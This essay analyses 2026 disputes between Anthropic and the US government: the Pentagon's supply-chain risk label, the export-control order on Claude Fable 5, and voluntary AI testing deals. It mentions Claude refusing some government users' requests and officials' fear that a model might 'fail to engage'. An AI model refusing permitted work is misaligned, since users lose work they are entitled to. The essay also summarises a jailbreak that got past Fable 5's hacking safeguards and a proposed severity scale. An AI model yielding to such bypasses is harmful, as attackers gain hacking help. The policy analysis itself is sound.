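A military operation abroad worsened the dispute. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation, and Michael later wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the department before the deadline that the company did not object to the operation.

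### The last four days

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The supply-chain risk label lets the department exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or tamper with, and no American company had ever received it. Treating Claude as too dangerous to use was inconsistent with treating it as essential, so Anthropic had some reason to suspect a bluff. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

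The two sides kept talking. On the morning of the deadline, Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team would remove the words "as appropriate" from the Pentagon's commitments, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reports in the New York Times and the Atlantic. Earlier drafts had repeatedly used such phrases, which would have let officials decide later how far a promise applied.

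By the afternoon, the two sides still disagreed about bulk data on Americans. Michael wanted permission to use Claude on unclassified commercial data, including people's locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, it wanted a legally binding guarantee that commercial data on Americans would be off limits, but the Pentagon refused.

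The negotiators also discussed keeping Claude in the cloud instead of building it into weapons. Anthropic rejected this because a model in a distant data centre could still make battlefield decisions for a drone connected to it. It offered, though, to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous systems more reliable.

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out at agencies such as the Pentagon. Shortly before 5 p.m. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was in a meeting and wanted more time. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced the designation, barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and called the decision final.

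### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman of OpenAI had called Michael on 25 February, the day after the ultimatum. They had a rough framework within a day and settled the last details late on 27 February. The Pentagon got the phrase it wanted, but OpenAI also got something:

| Issue | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
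| Autonomous weapons | A contractual ban while the models are too unreliable | Use through the cloud only, which OpenAI says rules such weapons out |
| How the limits work | Promises in the contract | Technical guardrails based on OpenAI's own safety principles |

OpenAI therefore relied on the cloud arrangement that Anthropic had considered inadequate. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until 2025, saw another weakness in OpenAI's statement that its technology would not "direct" autonomous weapons. That wording could still allow a model to be part of such a weapon if the model did not make the final decision.

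The practical difference between the two sets of terms depends on what happens when one of OpenAI's guardrails blocks a lawful military request. If the Pentagon can insist on removing the guardrail, OpenAI gave up far more than Anthropic was willing to. If it can't, OpenAI may have kept more control than Anthropic had, since Anthropic's two limits did not block any use of the software.

### Talks and lawsuits after the deadline

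Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under a defence procurement statute before Lin in California, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. It had to challenge the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

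Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models, but stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

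In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He found that the company had a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

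The courts applied different definitions. The defence statute concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the 2018 law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that the 2018 law could cover a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the different definitions do not explain why the two courts disagreed about the government's motive on largely the same record.

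Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same supply chain designation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

As a result, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider bans. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that contractors need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

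On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

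### Who should decide on lawful uses

The government argued that public authorities should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses a supplier's chief executive. A limit may also be unclear in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. An officer with minutes to act could reasonably find that requirement intolerable.

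Amodei said publicly that the department, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that a company may decide what it sells, and that Anthropic knew better than its customer where Claude was likely to fail. Rinehart accepts that the state should decide what counts as lawful military use, but not that it may retaliate against a company that turns down the new terms.

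Shoker thought that Anthropic's demands largely matched existing American law. A Pentagon directive, for example, already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little at first. But the Pentagon can rewrite its directive alone, while it would need Anthropic's consent to change a contract. The limits therefore mattered most for uses that were illegal but might become legal, and for uses of commercial data that the law already allowed.

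### Did each side misjudge the other?

Of Fearon's three causes of war, private information would explain the failed talks if each side thought the other would give in.

Anthropic and the Pentagon each had some reason to think the other would give way. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions, so officials might have expected it to drop the last two under pressure. Anthropic was the only company that had supplied AI for classified systems during the Pentagon's pilot programme, so it could expect a replacement to take time. Hegseth mentioned other suppliers, but he had reason to do so whether or not one was ready. Michael's talks with OpenAI began the next day, and nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic knew how quickly they were progressing.

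A rival supplier of this kind is a hidden outside option. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon, net of its price, without limits and 70 with a ban on analysing commercial data. If the Pentagon has no other supplier, it should accept the ban, because 70 is better than nothing, but if it can get 80 from OpenAI without the ban, it should refuse. If Anthropic doesn't know about OpenAI's offer, it may hold out for the ban when the Pentagon no longer has a reason to accept it.

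Knowing about the offer might not have changed Anthropic's answer. Amodei had offered to help the department leave, so he was apparently prepared to lose the contract. If Anthropic would not sell Claude without the ban, and the Pentagon preferred OpenAI to Claude with the ban, there was no bargaining range and parting was efficient for both. The talks would then have failed because the two sides had incompatible preferences rather than because either misjudged something.

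Anthropic's refusal is fairly good evidence that it meant what it said. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the contract. But it may have expected a court to block some of the measures, and refusing may even have attracted customers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the court mentioned some evidence in its April order that the company had benefited financially.

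Misjudgment could explain why the talks lasted until the deadline, but it doesn't explain the designation. Once Anthropic had refused, the Pentagon knew its answer and could have cancelled the contract and gone to OpenAI.

### Promises that were hard to check

Anthropic clearly worried that the Pentagon would not keep to the spirit of an agreement. That would explain the argument over "as appropriate" and the demand for a binding guarantee on commercial data. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have depended on someone else to report a breach, however well the clause was worded. It had tolerated this problem since 2024, which suggests that poor monitoring alone would not have prevented a deal.

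The government said it could not trust Anthropic either. It told Lin that the company might secretly change a future version of Claude to suit its own moral views, whatever the contract allowed. Katsas accepted a similar argument, that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic had trained it not to. Claude had already refused some requests from government users. One such user, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

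Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely, so it would still depend on how Anthropic trained the next one.

Any AI supplier might secretly ignore its contract, but this concern is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum. If the Pentagon thought Anthropic might do so, the company's signature on "all lawful uses" would not have made Claude any safer. Yet Hegseth asked for that signature, and Michael was still trying to get an agreement on 4 March. OpenAI had meanwhile won the right to build its own guardrails, which are also restrictions that a supplier puts into its product. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, though they had known Anthropic for longer.

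### Could they have split the difference?

Most of the issues in dispute could be divided. The negotiators separated classified material from commercial data, and they could have gone further, for example by allowing Claude to analyse location records but not browsing histories, or by requiring a warrant. Anthropic objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because it was not yet reliable enough, but did not rule out such use permanently. An agreement could have set a test that a future model would have to pass first.

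The principle of who decides was harder to divide. Hegseth would have seen even one exception that Anthropic could enforce as a veto. But the OpenAI agreement avoided this problem by combining a promise about all lawful purposes with guardrails that the supplier designs. Michael's "very close" email also suggests that the remaining gap with Anthropic was small, although he said he was running out of time and so had a reason to sound optimistic.

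### The value of a public example

The Pentagon was about to renegotiate all its AI contracts, so other suppliers were watching. Suppose that designating Anthropic costs the department $50 million more than quietly replacing it. If ten other suppliers would each have demanded limits that cost the department $10 million, and the designation deters all ten from doing so, the department saves $100 million, for a net gain of $50 million. Shoker thought the confrontation was partly a show of strength, because accepting Anthropic's terms would have set a precedent.

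The timing fits this explanation. Trump told Hegseth on the morning of 27 February that he had already written his post, and he published it before the deadline. Hegseth announced the designation before his officials had written the memo justifying it, and only 49 days into the 180-day period he had allowed for changing contracts. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". She thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company.

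This explanation could still be correct even though the D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's opinions did not cause the exclusion. A government could punish one supplier to deter others from refusing its terms, without caring what any of them says about AI regulation. The two courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against speech, a question that matters a great deal under the First Amendment but less for bargaining.

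The designation itself has a more ordinary explanation. Cancelling Anthropic's contract would have left Claude inside products that other contractors sold to the Pentagon. Government lawyers made this argument to Lin, who noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

Concern about subcontractors does not explain the wider measures. Trump's order covered agencies with no part in national security. Hegseth's ban covered contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed it. Officials may have acted partly from anger, since Michael had publicly called Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex" during the talks. Anger is hard to distinguish from strategy because both would have led to a harsh, public punishment.

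Other suppliers could draw mixed lessons from Anthropic's case. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. OpenAI had outlined its agreement after the threat but before the designation, so the designation did not produce that deal. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. Two months later the government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Even so, a supplier with something the government badly wanted could conclude that it could refuse a demand and survive.

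## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Less than four months after Anthropic turned down the Pentagon, other officials asked it to take a new model off the market. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to comply. It did not agree in time, and the Commerce Department restricted the model that evening. As a result, most of the bargaining took place while Anthropic was losing business.

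### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

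Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent that other companies' leading models worried him too. At least five more companies contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

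On 12 June Anthropic's Dario Amodei had three calls with officials including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

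### What each side knew

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not describe the security problem in any detail, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of it. Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the order did mention a general risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models.

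Officials thought they had proof because they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency. They may also have had a concern they did not share. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the June order to similar fears. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations with it, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. If Chinese access was the real concern, Amodei's arguments on 12 June did not address it.

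Anthropic knew its own safeguards better than the government did, but it had a reason to play down any weakness in them. It said the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair statutory process, but it objected to the evidence and procedure in this case.

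Outside experts also disagreed about the danger. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and the number later passed 120. The companies that had called officials evidently saw a greater danger. Administration officials said these companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the underlying model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

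The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Both sides could be sincere if officials took a request for more time as a refusal. Officials also said they were first told Amodei was at a wellness retreat, which the company called "absolutely false", according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*.

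### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides talked almost every day. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks said this reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for a list of approved organisations. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed off the market. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

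Lutnick named three conditions, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic described its own commitments at greater length, and some further details come only from unnamed sources in the press:

| Term | Who has confirmed it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Look for security risks and fix them | Department and company | Anthropic says a new safeguard blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
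| Report malicious activity | Department and company | Anthropic says it will tell officials about significant misuse and ways round its safeguards |
| Help develop standards for future models | Department and company | Anthropic describes a voluntary standard for the whole industry |
| Government testing of the new safeguards | Company | Anthropic says the department's testing centre found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong |
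| Early access to later models | Company | It applies to models that advance abilities relevant to national security; Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions only unspecified cooperation on "releases" |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | Company | Anthropic gives no amounts |
| A promise to lift the order once officials' concerns were met | Press | Wingrove and Metz cite people familiar with the talks |

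It is hard to tell how much of this the government won through the order. Anthropic says its commitments combine new proposals with existing work, and it had already been doing pre-release testing with the government for nearly two years. As with OpenAI's safety committee, a settlement can include things a company was already doing. The new safeguard is a clearer change, and part of the burden falls on users, because it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

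Lutnick kept most of his power over Anthropic. In the 26 June letter, he reserved the right to adjust the licence rules if circumstances changed and to change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Who bore the cost of each day

Once the order was in force, delay was expensive for Anthropic. Its customers had to use weaker models or go to rivals. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it had just filed to go public. Prospective shareholders would want to know whether the government might switch off its best products again.

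The order harmed the government's interests too, but other people bore most of the harm, so officials could wait. Security teams lost a tool they used to find flaws before attackers did. The order also undercut an administration programme to sell American AI abroad, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out.

The Commerce Department also ran a legal risk. It had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill that would let it control remote access, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic could also have brought a strong case, but a lawsuit would have helped it only if a judge had suspended the order quickly. The earlier defence dispute had shown that courts could differ on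 whether to do so.

The partial clearance on 26 June made it easier for the government to wait, because many of the defenders who had complained got Mythos 5 back, while Anthropic still could not sell Fable 5. This was the best time for officials to extract more by delaying, yet they lifted the order four days later. They may already have had everything they wanted, or they may have cared more about the safeguards than about further concessions.

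A party can sometimes prove its costs by holding out, but Anthropic's 18 days without Fable 5 prove little about them, because the company could not end the suspension alone. It needed time to build a new safeguard, and then Lutnick's consent.

### How testing narrowed the disagreement

Anthropic had said on 12 June that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Officials could not check a claim about how much a pause would hurt, but they could check this one if they had more than 90 minutes. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws.

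An invented example shows why this kind of test matters. Suppose fixing a weakness takes 18 days, and keeping the model off the market costs the company and its customers $10 million a day, or $180 million in total. Leaving the model on sale during those 18 days will do $500 million of damage if the weakness is serious and none if it isn't.

| | Chance that the weakness is serious | Expected damage (millions of dollars) | Better choice, given a suspension cost of 180 |
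|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 5% | 25 | Keep selling |
| Officials before the test | 60% | 300 | Suspend |
| Officials after a reassuring test | 10% | 50 | Keep selling |

The company and the officials want different things at first because their estimates differ, even if they care equally about damage and lost sales. The test only has to bring the officials' estimate below 36%, where the expected damage equals the cost of the suspension, even if the company's estimate remains different.

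In the real dispute, officials kept Fable 5 off the market until the new safeguard was ready. Either the comparison with other models did not fully reassure them, or they were waiting for something else. The new safeguard let the two sides settle without agreeing on how serious the weakness had been. Anthropic still maintains that the weakness was minor, and Lutnick could say that the company had dealt with it.

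Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The company chose which models to compare, and the testing centre's favourable verdict on the safeguards is known only from Anthropic's summary. The 99% figure covers a single technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work against others.

### Could they have agreed without the suspension?

As in OpenAI's restructuring, the terms a company will accept depend on how likely it thinks the government is to carry out its threat. If an 18-day suspension would cost $180 million and the company puts the chance of one at 20%, it will accept terms that cost it up to $36 million. Once the suspension has begun, and the company expects it to last 18 days unless it gives in, that limit rises to $180 million. The government therefore needed the order only if its terms cost Anthropic more than the company would have accepted under the threat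 alone.

The eventual terms look fairly easy for Anthropic to meet. It built the safeguard in under three weeks, was already working with government testers, and had been helping officials for weeks with the approach behind that month's executive order on AI. Anthropic would probably have accepted most of the settlement if someone had proposed it on 11 June.

On 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to take the model down. This would have cost the company about as much per day as the order did, and there is no sign that officials said what would allow the model to return. Anthropic may have feared that a voluntary withdrawal would last indefinitely. The two sides might have agreed on a withdrawal of a few days, with a date for a joint test and a rule for what would happen after the result.

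Officials had reason not to wait for such a deal, because attackers could have used the weakness that night if it was as bad as officials thought. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That is easy to claim afterwards, but it is consistent with the government first asking for a voluntary withdrawal.

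Anthropic had reason to doubt the threat. The Commerce Department had never used these powers against an AI model, and a person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The White House said it had threatened export controls before, but Anthropic had heard no objection three days earlier and could easily have thought that officials would at least show it the evidence first.

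The government may also have gained more from the suspension itself than from the settlement it produced. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House. Like the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the order was an example to other developers. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

### Did criticism and competition move the government?

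Some press accounts say the government retreated because of criticism from industry and fears that foreign rivals would catch up. The Next Web notes that this is analysis, not an official explanation.

Some evidence supports this explanation. *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (Kachwala) reports that the signatories of the 14 June open letter asked officials to lift the order and said it was hampering defenders. Defenders were also the first to get a model back. Deutsche Bank's Jim Reid warned that a lasting ban would hurt American technology firms, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Officials also had a weak legal case, which they might have preferred not to defend.

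However, an agency worried only about security could have followed the same sequence. It would naturally readmit the organisations it trusts to protect important systems first and the general public last. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict a new model during the same fortnight, which would be odd if criticism had persuaded it to leave developers alone. Unnamed sources said officials had told Anthropic they would lift the order once their concerns were met. They lifted it after the company built a new safeguard.

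The safety work probably explains the terms of the settlement better than outside pressure does, but the pressure may explain why it came so quickly. The dates of the government's own tests would help separate the two explanations. If the testing centre had approved the new safeguard a week before 30 June, something else must have held up the release. If officials lifted the order before the tests were complete, pressure would be the more likely reason.

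### A scale for failed safeguards

On 12 June there was no agreed way to measure the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic has since proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, whose report had started the dispute, and other partners including Google and Microsoft.

The early draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return scores each jailbreak on four axes:

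| Axis | Question | What raises or lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Highest if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | Zero if it works on only one flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack? | Higher if the model does more of the work |
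| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Highest if it is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If there is no capability gain, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level, for example if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

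Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would score at or near 0 as well. An official who thought only Fable 5 could have produced those results would score it much higher. The scale would not have settled this argument on 12 June, but it would have shown both sides that they disagreed only about what other models could do. A government laboratory could compare the models itself, perhaps in a day or two.

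A shared scale would help more if the parties also agreed in advance what each level should lead to. For example, they could agree that a developer may keep selling a model at levels 0 to 2 while it repairs the safeguards, but must suspend it at levels 3 and 4. The developer would then know how to avoid a suspension, and officials would not have to decide what to threaten in an afternoon. The draft does not bind the government to any such rule, and Anthropic promises only to begin emergency measures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

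The parties could still disagree about the score. A developer has a reason to compare its model with the strongest rivals it can find, since this makes the capability gain look smaller. Officials may hold secret evidence about attackers that they cannot include in a public assessment. Raising a level also takes judgement, and the draft doesn't specify who would make the final decision.

A deeper problem is that the scale measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools. As public models improve, the same dangerous ability will score lower each year, even if attackers are doing more damage with it. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every company's leading models, but a scale that compares models with one another cannot show officials whether all of them have become too dangerous.

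## Voluntary testing and the White House accord, 2026

Apart from the export-control order, most of what the US government asked of AI developers in 2026 was voluntary. Companies agreed to government testing, early access and outside audits that no federal statute required. Economists who study pollution argue that companies make such promises because they expect something worse if they refuse.

### Signing to avoid a law

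Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while a legislature may impose its own rules if they fail. The company accepts voluntary terms if

*V* ≤ *p* × *L*,

where *V* is the cost of the voluntary terms, *L* is what the law would cost the company, and *p* is the chance of the law passing if there is no agreement.

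For the low-cost developer in the earlier audit menu, each unit of audit depth costs $4 million. An audit of depth *q* is worth 20*q* − *q*² to the government. In this example, there is a 50% chance that a law will require a depth of 8 if the two sides reach no agreement. That law would cost the developer $32 million, so its expected cost is $16 million and it will volunteer for a depth of up to 4. The government's expected value from waiting is 48 (half of 96), the same as the value of a guaranteed audit of depth about 2.8. Both sides would therefore accept any depth between 2.8 and 4.

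| Chance of the law | Shallowest audit the government accepts | Deepest audit the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Segerson and Miceli found that the result depends on who has the bargaining power and how strong the threat is. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, a voluntary audit of depth 4 produces a joint gain of 48 and one of depth 2.8 produces 37, compared with an average of 32 from waiting. A law that was certain to pass would produce 64, so officials who could have passed it lose by settling for a voluntary audit.

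The table assumes that the two sides agree on the chance of a law. If officials put it at 50% and the developer at 10%, officials will want a depth of at least 2.8 and the developer will offer no more than 0.8. Their estimates may differ because the developer knows how hard it is lobbying, while officials know more about what the president would sign.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models a company that can influence the threat of legislation itself. Citizens can get a law passed, but organising a campaign is expensive, so the company can prevent one by doing enough voluntarily. Suppose a campaign would certainly win a law requiring depth 8, worth 96 to the campaigners, but would cost them 60. They have no reason to campaign if they already have an audit worth 36 to them, which requires a depth of only 2. The developer then spends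 8 instead of 32, and the campaigners are no worse off than if they had campaigned and won. If organising cost them only 20, the developer would have to offer a depth of about 5.

A developer also has to keep its promise after the threat of a law has faded. In the first example, an audit of depth 4 costs 16 and the law would cost 32. Leaving aside its reputation and its own interest in safety, the developer will go through with the audit only if breaking its promise would raise the chance of a law by at least 50 percentage points, which it would not do once the legislature has lost interest.

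### What happened with pollution

Maxwell and his co-authors tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the political threat, and found that companies cut releases more in states where membership was higher.

It is harder to show that particular agreements worked. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) found that chemical companies that joined this 33/50 programme reduced their releases. But the law was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. When Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left those two out, she found no sign that joining had reduced releases of the other 15 in several industries.

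Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that then had no real penalties for members who ignored it, and found that its members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. One possible reason is that a weak programme attracts companies that want to look better than they are. A 2003 OECD review found few voluntary schemes that had clearly achieved more than companies would have done anyway.

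### The testing agreements of May

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. It had already renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

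The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after their public release. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, which show what an attacker could do after getting past them. Evaluators from other agencies can join in, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISI.)

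Google, Microsoft and xAI faced an implicit threat of regulation when they made their agreement with the US government. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* notes that the announcement came a day after the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group with the power to review models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

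The timing fits Segerson and Miceli's theory but is weak evidence for it. Three companies are unlikely to have negotiated the agreements in a day, though they may have heard about the plan before the press did. They may also have wanted the free testing that Anthropic and OpenAI already got from people with access to secret intelligence about attackers.

Chris Fall had just become director of CAISI, replacing Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom the administration had reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). With leadership changing this quickly, a developer sharing an unreleased model with the centre had to trust future directors as well as the current one.

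### The June order and GPT-5.6

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the executive order on early access. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get access next.

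The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, but a developer may not be able to tell in advance where the threshold is. The 30 days cover only the period before the model goes to the other trusted partners. The public launch may come later, so the order does not limit the total delay.

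An earlier draft had called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The shorter period may reflect lobbying by developers, but officials had also been fighting one another over the policy for months.

The order expressly rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence or approval process. Trump thereby lowered *p* in the formula before the agencies had begun to negotiate. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. Developers now had to consider existing powers that officials could use within hours, as well as laws that Congress might never pass.

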